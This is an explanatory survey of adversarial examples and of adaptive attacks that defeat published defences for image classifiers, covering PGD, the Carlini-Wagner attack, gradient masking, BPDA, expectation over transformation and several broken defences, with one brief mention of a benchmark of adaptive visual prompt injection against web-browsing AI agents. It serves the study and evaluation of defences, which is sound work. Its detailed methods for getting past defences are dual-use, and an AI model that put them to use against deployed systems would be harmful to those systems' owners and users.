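# Attacks that defeat adversarial defences, and their extension to other architectures and settings

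## What an attack on a defence is

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In the textbook case, a program changes each pixel of a photograph by an amount too small to notice, and an image classifier that had labelled the photograph correctly now mislabels it. The problem predates deep learning. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces it to work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to attacks on the linear classifiers in spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to compute such inputs for neural networks, and research on the subject has grown quickly since.

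A defence is a change to the model, its training or its surroundings that is meant to keep the model correct on adversarial inputs. Researchers have proposed many defences, with poor results so far. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that later work had quickly shown most papers proposing defences to be wrong. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, consider even the simplest version of the problem, small changes to images, still largely unsolved.

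Attacking a defence means looking for adversarial examples that get past it, within limits the defence's designers have stated. Most of the field's vocabulary describes those limits.

### What the attacker may do

Write x for the original input, y for its true label and f(x) for the label that the model gives. An altered input x′ is an adversarial example when two conditions hold together:

distance(x, x′) ≤ ε  and  f(x′) ≠ y

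The number ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. Without this limit, the attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, and the answer "dog" would be correct.

A norm measures the distance. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single input value. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, a common choice for images, all pixel values may change at once, each by up to 8 steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker can make a few large changes or many small ones within the same budget. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) also used ℓ0, which counts the altered pixels regardless of how much each changed. They noted that none of the three norms matches human perception perfectly.

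Real attackers do not limit their changes by a norm. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers found 100 adversarial samples among 4,600 that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without computing perturbations. Carlini and colleagues concede that a norm limit is artificial, but argue that a model which fails under small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail under realistic ones too. Resisting small changes is necessary for safety but far from sufficient. A precise limit also allows an experiment to contradict a defence's claim.

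The budget is one part of the threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may change. An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any wrong label, while a targeted attack must cause a specific wrong label chosen in advance, which is harder. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) point out in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that papers proposing attacks tend to report targeted results and papers proposing defences untargeted ones, because those results support the stronger claim in each case. The choice also depends on the data. ImageNet, a large photograph collection, has 1,000 classes, some of them so similar that confusing them is a minor error, such as mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman. For that reason, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used targeted attacks on ImageNet in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*.

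A white-box attacker knows the model's weights and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, which may be a full set of scores or just the winning label. Black-box attacks are still practical. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also train a substitute model, craft adversarial examples against it, and use them on the real target, because adversarial examples often transfer between models.

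The usual measure of an attack's outcome is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still gets right after the attack. Another measure is attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the stated goal. If two attacks each fool a model on 40% of the inputs, robust accuracy is 60% when they succeed on the same inputs and 20% when they succeed on entirely different ones. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to count an input as safe only when every attack has failed on it. The result is still an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because a better attack can lower it.

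### Why small changes are enough

A linear classifier is simple enough to show the whole mechanism. Suppose one takes a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels as 3,072 inputs, each between 0 and 1. It multiplies each input by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and outputs "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative.

An attacker who wants to lower the score subtracts ε from every input with a positive weight and adds ε to every input with a negative one. Each of the 3,072 changes lowers the total by 0.01 · ε, and the total falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights:

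ε · Σ|wᵢ| = (8/255) · 3,072 · 0.01 ≈ 0.96

A picture that scored +0.5 now scores −0.46, and the label flips. No single value has moved by more than about 3% of its range. (The sum ignores pixels already so close to black or white that they cannot move the full distance.)

The attack works because all the changes push in the same direction. If the attacker chose each sign at random, most of the contributions would cancel, and the typical shift would be ε · 0.01 · √3,072, or about 0.017, which is 55 times smaller. This is why a model can withstand random noise and still fail against a deliberate change of the same size.

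The argument comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Changing each of n inputs by ε can move a linear model's score by ε · m · n, where m is the average absolute weight, so the effect grows with the number of inputs even though no single input changes by more than ε. They tested this on a logistic regression model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. An attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%. That budget is large, but the digits are nearly pure black and white, and people can still read them.

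Goodfellow and colleagues also argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they, too, behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) followed the straight path from an image to its adversarial version and found that it crosses many separate linear pieces of the network, more than a path in a random direction does, so the linear assumption is false if read strictly. But Carlini and Wagner found that the target label's score rises almost in a straight line along such a path, with a correlation above 0.9. Both findings can be true, since a curve made of many short pieces may still be nearly straight. The linear account is probably best treated as exact for linear models and a rough guide for deep ones.

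### How an attack finds the change

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower its loss L, a number that is high when the answer is wrong. An attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to raise the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, shows which way to change each input value, and the software used to train networks can compute it with little computation.

Goodfellow and colleagues took a single step: move every input value by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. On a linear model this fast gradient sign method is exactly the attack worked out above. On a deep network the gradient changes along the way, so one large step often misses. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps and corrects its course after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the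 ℓ∞ version as

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

where α is the step size, usually much smaller than ε. The attack starts at a random point inside the budget, computes the gradient there and takes a step. The projection Π then puts the result back inside the budget: any value that has drifted more than ε from the original goes back to exactly ε away. Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1. After some tens to thousands of rounds the attacker checks the label and, if it is still right, can start again from another random point.

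Such a search is not guaranteed to find the worst change, because the loss surface of a deep network has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The peaks it reached were far apart but had nearly the same loss, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. Their evidence came from networks with ordinary training and networks with adversarial training, which uses adversarial examples generated during training. It does not apply to a defence with gradient masking, where adversarial examples still exist but the gradients don't help an attacker find them.

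PGD fixes the budget and looks for the highest loss. The attack of Carlini and Wagner turns the problem round and looks for the smallest change that succeeds. For a target label t it minimises

‖δ‖ₚ + c · g(x + δ)

over the change δ. The first term is the size of the change in the chosen norm. The second is a penalty that is positive while the model prefers some other label and reaches zero when t draws level:

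g(x′) = max( highest score among labels other than t − score of t, 0 )

The scores here are the model's raw outputs, before it converts them into probabilities. The constant c sets how much weight the loss gets relative to distance. If c is too small, the search hardly leaves the original image and fails, but if c is too large, the search succeeds with a bigger change than necessary. So the attack repeats the whole minimisation with different values of c, using binary search to find the smallest one that works. This gives a distance for every input, and the share of inputs whose distance exceeds ε estimates robust accuracy at that budget.

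Carlini and Wagner compared seven penalties, and attacks using the best one found changes about a third the size of those found with the worst. The worst was cross-entropy, the standard training loss, which earlier papers had mostly used.

### Why the attack has to fit the defence

Carlini and Wagner built their attacks to test defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first. Distillation had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The new attacks succeeded on every image, which showed that the distilled network still had adversarial examples that the earlier attacks had failed to find.

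An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs after the defence is complete and with knowledge of how it works. A static test runs an existing attack unchanged. Carlini and colleagues distrust static tests because researchers have tuned every existing attack on existing defences, so there is a good chance that it will work badly on a new defence even if that defence is no safer.

*Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026), a privacy paper, tests a defence against both a naive attacker and one who knows about the defence. Each tries to work out which data went into a tokenizer, the component that cuts text into pieces for a language model. The defence removes selected tokens. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means a perfect attack, the naive attacker scored 0.548. The attacker who knew about the removal measured a different property of the vocabulary and scored 0.694.

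A standard attack can have the wrong objective. Some defences add dummy classes, which are extra outputs that stand for no real category. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) explains that an attack designed only to push the correct label out of first place will drive the input into a dummy class, because that is the easiest way to do it, and this does the defence no harm. The test then overstates the defence's robustness by a wide margin. This happens even with AutoAttack, a popular package. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes it as a combination of four different attacks with fixed settings and automatic checks that they have converged. Such a package is a good minimum test for a defence.

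Carlini and colleagues argue for assuming that the attacker knows the defence's design, even though a real attacker might not. They rely on Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography that a system should stay secure when everything about it except a small secret is public. The secret must be easy to replace, and nobody should be able to work it out by querying the system. Random numbers that the defence draws afresh for each input qualify, but a single fixed random vector added to every output does not, because the attacker can subtract the expected output from the observed one to recover the vector. They consider testing against an attacker who knows nothing of the defence a bare minimum, and think that such an attacker's failure is very little evidence of how later attacks will perform.

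An attacker can know a defence's design without having the model's weights. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), which tests AI agents that browse the web, gives its adaptive attacker the defence's prompts and decision rules but no weights or gradients. The attacker can refine the attack over up to 10 rounds of queries.

Even when designers try to test a defence adaptively, they can overestimate its robustness. Tramèr and colleagues re-examined thirteen published defences, nearly all of which the designers had tried to evaluate adaptively. Using existing techniques, they reduced the accuracy of every one to substantially below what had been claimed. The designers had often reused an attack adapted to an earlier defence without considering what they should change for their own.

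### One success against many failures

Athalye and colleagues write that an attacker has to demonstrate only one way past a defence, while a defender must show that no attack can succeed. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, finds the same asymmetry throughout computer security, where an observation can show that a system is insecure but none can show that an arbitrary system is secure.

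If an image classifier takes 3,072 input values and each can move up to 8 steps up or down, each value has 17 possible settings, and one small picture has roughly 10³⁷⁸⁰ permitted versions. Nobody can try them all, and sampling them at random is close to useless. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An attack searches far better than random sampling, but when it finds nothing, either no adversarial example exists or the search was poor. In the experience of Carlini and colleagues, the cause is often a correctable mistake in the attack.

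Failed attacks are still some evidence that a defence works. Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, compare security claims with scientific generalisations, which one counterexample can refute but no number of confirming observations can prove. Scientists still rely on such generalisations once serious attempts to refute them have failed. By that standard, confidence in a defence should be proportional to how hard capable people have tried to break it, and a week of running standard tools justifies very little. The alternative is a proof that no change within the budget alters the model's answer, which gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. Such proofs generally cover only the specific inputs checked.

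To refute a defence's claim, which is normally a percentage, an attacker has to push robust accuracy below the stated figure; fooling the model on one picture is not enough. The attack must also respect the stated threat model. If designers claim robustness to ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, Carlini and colleagues would not call adversarial examples within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 a break, though such examples may be worth knowing about. A break does not show that the underlying idea is worthless. Tramèr and colleagues allow that some versions of the techniques they defeated may well improve robustness, but ask anyone who claims this to support it with a strong adaptive evaluation.

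## Attacks on defences that hide the gradient

Gradient masking makes gradient attacks fail even though adversarial examples still exist within the perturbation budget. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of an undefended classifier whose output scores are rounded extremely finely. The rounding hardly changes the labels, so nearly every input that fooled the original model also fools the new one. But each score is now a step function, so its gradient is zero or undefined everywhere and PGD never leaves its starting point. An attacker can recover the slope by comparing the scores at two nearby points with several steps between them.

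*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) counts a gradient as masked if it is too small, too noisy or points the wrong way, whether or not the designer intended this. A truly robust model has decision boundaries further from the data, whereas in a masked model, as *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) describes it, only the direction of the gradient has changed.

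### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation is the classic case. It works through the softmax, the function that turns a network's raw scores z into probabilities:

probability of label i = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

T is a temperature, normally 1, and raising it makes the probabilities more even. The designer trains a first network at a high temperature, such as 100, and records the probabilities it gives for each training image (for example, 80% "seven" and 20% "one"). The designer then trains a second network of the same size to reproduce those probabilities, also at T = 100, and sets T back to 1 when the second network is in use.

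Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, attributed the defence's success to distillation shrinking the gradients that attackers use by a factor of 10³⁰. Carlini and Wagner traced the small gradients to the size of the network's scores, not to insensitivity to small changes in the input. During training, the scores are divided by 100 before they reach the softmax, so the network learns to make them about 100 times larger. After training, the division is removed and the softmax receives the larger scores. Carlini and Wagner measured an average score size of 5.8 without distillation and 482 with it.

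If an ordinary network scores the correct label 10 points above another label, the other label's probability is about e⁻¹⁰, or 0.00005, which is small but usable. Multiplying the scores by 100 increases the lead to 1,000 points and reduces the probability to about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to exactly zero. The gradient of the usual loss depends on these probabilities, so it becomes zero as well.

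The attacker can undo this by dividing the scores by T before computing the gradient. This doesn't change the order of the scores, so every label stays the same. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, made this change and two smaller ones to an attack that switches a few pixels fully on or off. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the original attack produced the attacker's chosen label on 0.45% of images. The modified attack succeeded on 96.4%, changing 36 pixels on average. It succeeded on 86% against an ordinary network, but they note that this comparison is not entirely fair because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks.

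In the original experiments, raising the temperature from 1 to 100 cut the attack's success rate from 91% to 0.5%, which suggested that higher temperatures made networks more robust. When Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment with their own ℓ2 attack, they found almost no correlation (−0.05) between temperature and the distance to the adversarial examples. The temperature had only affected how often the older attacks failed. They also broke the defence without using its gradients, by crafting adversarial examples that an ordinary network misclassified with high confidence and transferring them to the distilled network. The success rate reached 100%. The examples needed a larger margin of confidence to transfer to the distilled network than to another ordinary one, so distillation had some effect.

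*On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that distillation also stops the fast gradient sign method. Carlini and Wagner found that it does so even after the division by T, and could not explain why. This did little to support the defence, because stronger attacks still worked. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) accepts that attackers can evade the original defence and proposes a variant.

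### Seven defences out of nine

To find out how common this was, Athalye and colleagues examined the nine defences at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without proof. Seven relied on what the researchers called obfuscated gradients, which is gradient masking that necessarily results from a defence's design. They distinguished three types.

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because the defence contains a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding, or one that is numerically unstable.
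- Stochastic gradients come from defences that make random choices for each input. A gradient computed for one set of choices is a poor guide to the next.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence runs a network many times in a loop. The gradient has to pass back through all the repetitions and shrinks to nothing or grows without limit.

For shattered gradients, the attacker substitutes a smooth function, as the next part explains. If the defence makes random choices, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). If the defence uses a long loop to project an image onto a set of "clean" images, the attacker can search directly among images that the loop would leave unchanged.

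Athalye and colleagues used these tools to reduce the accuracy of six of the seven defences to 9% or less. The six included stochastic activation pruning, random resizing, PixelDefend and a statistical detector. The seventh, Defense-GAN, kept an accuracy of 55%. The two defences that did not obfuscate gradients were both forms of adversarial training, and their claims held up. The better known, by Mądry and colleagues, kept an accuracy of 47% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

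The study also lists five warning signs. Each is a result that a properly working attack should not produce.

1. One-step attacks beat iterative ones. An iterative attack should be strictly stronger, so it has probably got stuck.
2. Black-box attacks beat white-box ones, although the white-box attacker knows everything the black-box attacker does and more.
3. With an unlimited budget, the attack still fails on some inputs. It could have replaced the whole image.
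4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
5. A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

These signs can reveal unintentional gradient masking. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) attacked models for reading paper ballots with a budget of 255/255, enough to turn any image into any other. One iterative attack still left a model with 16% accuracy. The models had no defence, so the attack must have been at fault and needed refining.

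### A substitute for the backward pass

Many defences put a preprocessor g in front of an ordinary classifier. JPEG compression is an example: the hope is that compression will discard the attacker's changes along with other fine detail. By the chain rule, the gradient that the attacker needs is

∇ₓ L(g(x)) = J(x)ᵀ · ∇L(g(x))

where J(x) records how each output of g responds to each input. The second factor is the classifier's own gradient, taken at the compressed image, and the attacker can compute it as usual. The trouble is J(x). Compression rounds numbers, so J(x) is zero or undefined, and the product is useless.

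But the designer needs g(x) to look much like x, or the classifier would fail on ordinary pictures. If g(x) ≈ x, then g behaves on a large scale like the function that changes nothing, whose J is the identity matrix. Putting the identity in place of J(x) gives

∇ₓ L(g(x)) ≈ ∇L(g(x))

The attacker compresses the image with the real compressor, computes the classifier's gradient at the result, applies that gradient to the uncompressed image, and repeats.

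This is the simplest case of backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. In general, the step that hides the gradient may be anywhere in the network and need not resemble the identity. The attacker looks for a smooth function s that roughly imitates it, then runs the real step on the forward pass, which computes the output, and substitutes s on the backward pass, which computes the gradient. Each gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more iterations, but the errors tend to average out.

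Using s in both directions would be simpler, but the attacker would then be optimising against a different model. Athalye and colleagues tried this on two defences and found it completely ineffective on one and many times less effective on the other.

They attacked five input transformations for ImageNet: cropping and rescaling, reducing the number of brightness levels, JPEG compression, and two methods that rebuild parts of the image. The strongest defence had kept over 60% accuracy, which its designers attributed partly to attackers not knowing its random choices. BPDA with the identity function as the substitute was enough for JPEG compression and reduced brightness levels. Cropping needed EOT, and the two rebuilding methods needed both EOT and BPDA because they are random and non-differentiable. The attacks reduced the strongest defence's accuracy to 0%, and every targeted attack produced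 its target label.

A substitute gradient is not always better than the real one. *Keep It Real* (2025) repeated the experiment with modern compressors, which are themselves neural networks. The results for two of them show opposite patterns (accuracy in %):

| Compressor | No attack | Real gradient | Identity substitute | Learned substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.73 | 78.84 | 10.94 | 0.98 |
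| HiFiC | 61.53 | 11.83 | 44.65 | 24.04 |

An evaluator has to try both the real gradient and the identity approximation, because the better choice depends on the defence. The real gradient is useless for attacking Hyperprior, and an evaluation that used only that gradient would have reported a nearly perfect defence. But it works best against HiFiC, where using only the identity would have overestimated the defence by more than 30 points.

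### Thermometer encoding

The attack on thermometer encoding uses the general form of BPDA. The encoding's designers wanted to break the near-linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. They replaced each pixel value with a row of l zeros and ones, in which entry k is 1 when the value exceeds k/l. With ten levels, 0.66 exceeds the thresholds from 0.1 to 0.6 and becomes 1111110000.

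A small change to the pixel usually leaves the code as it was, and then suddenly flips a digit, so the gradient is zero or undefined. The identity can't serve as a substitute here, because one number goes in and ten come out. Athalye and colleagues used

sₖ(x) = min( max(x − k/l, 0), 1 )

For 0.66 this gives 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and four zeros. Rounding every entry up restores the real code. (The paper has rounding down, which must be a slip, since that would turn all ten entries into zeros.) Each of the first six entries rises by 1 for every unit the pixel rises, and the last four do not move. The gradient for the pixel is therefore the sum of the gradients for its first six code entries:

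∂L/∂x ≈ ∂L/∂τ₁ + ∂L/∂τ₂ + … + ∂L/∂τ₆

where τₖ is entry k of the code. That is enough for PGD to choose a direction. The budget was 0.031, which cannot carry 0.66 past a threshold, but it can carry 0.69 past 0.7 and turn the code into 1111111000. If pixel values are evenly spread, about six in ten lie close enough to one of the ten-level thresholds to flip a digit.

The designers tested the encoding with their own attack, built for encoded inputs. Under that attack, the model kept 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the encoding alone and 80% when adversarial training was added. BPDA reduced accuracy with the encoding alone to 0%, or to 1% with half the perturbation budget. It reduced accuracy with both to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The combination did worse because the model had trained only against the designers' weak attack.

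The designers' results already included one of the warning signs. Adversarial examples transferred from another model cut accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%.

### Thirteen more defences

After 2018, designers began to test their defences routinely against adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues estimated that almost no defences had such tests in 2017, a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They broke thirteen defences from recent conferences. All the design groups they contacted acknowledged that the attacks worked, except one that did not reply.

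Earlier papers had mostly shown only the final, successful attack. Tramèr and colleagues described how they arrived at each one, including their first guesses and failures, and identified recurring themes. They mainly advise keeping the attack as close as possible to plain gradient descent and complicating it only when that fails. The attack should cover the whole defence, including preprocessing, and concentrate on whichever component matters most. Its loss must be a good proxy for success, since even a perfect optimiser is no use if the highest loss does not mean a wrong label. Sometimes a different goal is easier to reach, such as matching the internal features of an image from another class. If gradients work badly, a black-box search may do better. A defence that includes adversarial training needs a strong attack during training. They did not think these themes amounted to a recipe,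 and argued that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

Some defences could be defeated just by including every part of them in the attack. One defence compressed images with a Fourier-type transform, and its designers had tested it on adversarial examples made for the classifier without the transform. Because every operation in the transform was differentiable, the attack could compute gradients through it. The attack then fooled the model with a median change of 14.8 pixels, compared with about 15 for an undefended model.

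Two of the thirteen defences resemble defensive distillation. One produced a top score near 0 and other scores near −200. Dividing the scores by a constant, the fix used against distillation, lowered accuracy only from 24% to 18%. The model assigned each image to the nearest of several fixed points, one for each class, so the attackers replaced the usual loss with the distance to a wrong class's point. Minimising that distance brought accuracy below 0.5%. The other defence combined several networks through a chain of exponentials and logarithms that largely cancelled out mathematically but made the computed gradients unstable. Removing the redundant operations and changing the loss lowered accuracy from a reported 57% to below 20%, and repeated targeted attacks lowered it to below 5%.

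### k-winners-take-all

*Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (2019) introduced a defence that masks gradients on purpose, though most defences that mask them do so by accident. An ordinary network passes each layer's outputs through a function that sets negative values to zero. The defence replaces this function with one that keeps the k largest outputs of a layer and sets the rest to zero. The best reported results came from setting k to a tenth of the layer's outputs, so a layer with 1,000 outputs keeps 100.

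If a layer has outputs 0.52, 0.51 and 0.10, and k is 1, it passes on 0.52, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the image lowers the first output to 0.50, the layer passes on 0, 0.51 and 0 instead, so the next layer receives a very different input. A deep network repeats this at every layer.

Tramèr and colleagues plotted the gap between the correct label's score and the next highest score as they moved away from an image in a random direction. The gap stayed roughly constant between jumps to new levels, all while the input changed by no more than 0.1%. A gradient computed on one of these plateaus contains no information about the jumps. When they ran PGD for 400 steps, the loss fluctuated wildly with no reliable trend, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance.

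The designers had run their attacks for only 20 to 40 steps without restarts. Their black-box test used adversarial examples transferred from an independently trained copy of the network, and they considered this the strongest black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues disagree, because two networks with the same design but different starting weights can differ greatly internally, and transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time. Such an attack can hardly refute the designers' claim of 50% robust accuracy for their best model.

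The successful attack ignored the local plateaus and estimated the slope of the wider surface. At each step it drew random perturbations δ with a standard deviation of 8/255, the size of the budget, and averaged the gradients on both sides of the image. Up to a constant factor, the estimate is

g(x) = (1/M) · Σⱼ [ ∇L(x + δⱼ) + ∇L(x − δⱼ) ],  j = 1, …, M/2

with M = 20,000. Gradients that reflect only the accidents of one plateau tend to cancel, and any direction they share remains. The attack took 100 such steps, which makes two million gradients for a single image. That is expensive, but a defence that merely raises the attacker's computing bill has not removed any adversarial examples.

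On CIFAR-10, the model without adversarial training fell from a claimed 13.1% to 0%, and the model with it fell from 50.0% to 0.16%. As with thermometer encoding, the defence had spoiled adversarial training, which would have given real robustness on its own.

### Whether the warning signs are enough

A defence can show none of the five signs of masking and still be unsound. Athalye and colleagues had cautioned that their list might not cover every case, but many later papers treated the absence of these signs as enough to show that a defence was sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents a counterexample, parametric noise injection, which adds random noise inside a network and learns during training how strong the noise should be.

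They trained a network adversarially on 100 ImageNet classes with a budget of 4/255. Under PGD, it kept 50.9% accuracy without the noise and 60.6% with it, so the noise appeared to help. When they averaged each gradient over 25 draws of the noise, accuracy with the noise fell to 44.5%, lower than without it. They recommend adding EOT to the checklist, but warn that the checklist may still miss some cases. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes strong gradient masking in a fully differentiable model with no step like JPEG compression.

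Papers still use the list as a test. *MPD-SGR* (2025), a defence for spiking networks, relies on it to rule out obfuscation. *Fluently Lying* (2026) relies mainly on the finding that transfer attacks did worse than white-box ones, which is weak evidence because transfer attacks often fail anyway. It also reports that the attack's effect grew steadily with more steps, and leaves query-based attacks and the full AutoAttack package to future work.

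*DRIFT* (2025) checks that gradients are neither tiny nor huge, and that they agree with the change in loss over a short step in a random direction. This would catch the finely rounded scores if the step were long enough to change the rounded score, but it could miss the plateaus of k-winners-take-all because the longest step is 0.01 in ℓ2 distance. On a 224 by 224 ImageNet picture, an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 allows an ℓ2 change of about 6, roughly 600 times as far. A gradient can therefore be accurate over the distance checked but useless over the distance an attack can cover.

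*DIGN* (2026) reports robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 75.8% under a BPDA attack and 75.7% under Square, which uses only the model's scores and up to 5,000 queries per image. Agreement between a method that needs gradients and one that doesn't is better evidence than the checklist. But the BPDA attack ran for only 20 steps from one starting point, far fewer than the attacks that broke the defences above. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that no unified procedure for detecting masking yet covers deterministic, random, multimodal and agentic systems. The same mistake has appeared in privacy research, where *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) found that defences against reconstructing training data often changed the gradients and leaked much more under adaptive attacks.

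A different approach is to test the attack. The evaluator retrains the model's last layer so that every input is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then runs the attack. If the attack misses any of these examples, it is too weak to evaluate the real defence. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) applied this test to a defence that combines predictions from many layers and several noisy copies of the image. The original evaluation passed this test only 60% of the time.

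That defence masked its gradients, although its designers had a better argument than most that it didn't. When they started from a blank image and followed the gradient towards "cat", cat-like features appeared, so the gradients evidently carried some information. The masking came mainly from the rule for combining the layers' predictions, which sorts the scores and picks one from near the top. Zhang and colleagues replaced this rule with a plain average, found adversarial examples for the simplified model, and transferred them to the real one. By also using EOT, more steps and a different loss, they reduced accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

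### Bugs in the evaluation, and Sabre

The first version of that attack reported accuracy close to zero because of a bug, which Fort (2025) identified in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured its budget of 8/255 from the previous round's output instead of from the original image, so the changes could add up to 160/255. Fort, who had co-designed the defence, got a preliminary accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100 with a stronger model and a correct budget. Zhang and colleagues fixed the bug, and the figures above come from their corrected version. They now save the adversarial examples to disk and check them with a separate program.

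Sabre, a defence that transforms an image before the classifier receives it, had bugs on the defender's side. Its paper was accepted at IEEE S&P 2024, a top computer security conference. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, noticed that the reported results were impossible. The paper claimed over 60% accuracy on MNIST at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so an attacker with that budget can turn every digit into the same mid-grey square. With ten equally common classes, a model that gives every image the same answer is right 10% of the time. The paper also reported 94% accuracy under attack and 83% without one. The authors replied that the defence had removed noise from the images. Carlini pointed out that an attack that changed nothing would then have been stronger than the ones they had used.

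The cause was the evaluation code's use of BPDA, which replaced the gradient of Sabre's transformation with a substitute, although the real gradient worked better. Carlini removed the substitution by changing one line, and accuracy fell to 0%.

According to Carlini, whose account is the source for both sides of the exchange, the authors replied that their first code release had been incomplete. The new release added a step that rounds pixel values to a number of decimals set by a parameter named eps. When eps is 0.3, the usual budget for MNIST, the formula gives zero decimals, so the step rounds every pixel to black or white. The paper had not described this step. The authors said that it was not fundamental to the method and that they had left it out for lack of space. Carlini objected that if the defence needed the step, it belonged in the paper, and if not, the defence was already broken.

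The rounding step did need a substitute gradient, and this time the evaluation had none. Adding one took another one-line change, and Carlini (2024) reports that accuracy then fell below the baseline's. The authors said CIFAR-10 needed a further correction, but for six weeks they supplied neither code nor a description. In late May they sent a patch of about 300 lines, with changes that were again missing from the paper. Carlini commented out one line during the attack, and accuracy returned to 0%.

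## Attacks on randomised and purifying defences

Some defences make random choices each time they classify an input, so the same picture can get different labels. Purifying defences clean the picture with a generative model or a compressor before classifying it, and the best-known ones are also random. In both cases, the attacker must use gradients that are noisy, slow to compute, or both. The evaluator must also decide what counts as an error when the label varies, and that decision can change the measured accuracy as much as the attack does.

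### Averaging over the random choices

Suppose a defence draws a random transformation t from a distribution T and classifies t(x) instead of x. The attacker doesn't know which t will come up next, but does know T, and can try to raise the average loss:

J(x) = E[ L(t(x), y) ],  with t drawn from T

The distribution does not depend on x, so the gradient of this average is the average of the gradients. The attacker estimates it from k random draws:

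∇J(x) = E[ ∇ₓL(t(x), y) ] ≈ (1/k) · Σᵢ ∇ₓL(tᵢ(x), y),  i = 1, …, k

This is EOT, and the rest of PGD stays the same. The error of the estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. Suppose the true average gradient for one pixel is 1, and single draws are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 3. PGD uses only the sign of the estimate, which is right about 63% of the time with one draw, 85% with the average of ten, and more than 99.9% with the average of a hundred. Errors also tend to cancel over many PGD steps, so a modest k is often enough.

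Stochastic activation pruning randomly sets some of a network's internal values to zero at each layer, with probabilities that depend on their size, and scales up the rest. Its designers had tested it against a single gradient step based on one random draw. Athalye and colleagues broke it by taking many steps, averaging the gradient over ten draws at each step, and fixing a division by numbers close to zero that had made the gradients explode. Their attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% at ε = 0.015 and to 0% at ε = 0.031.

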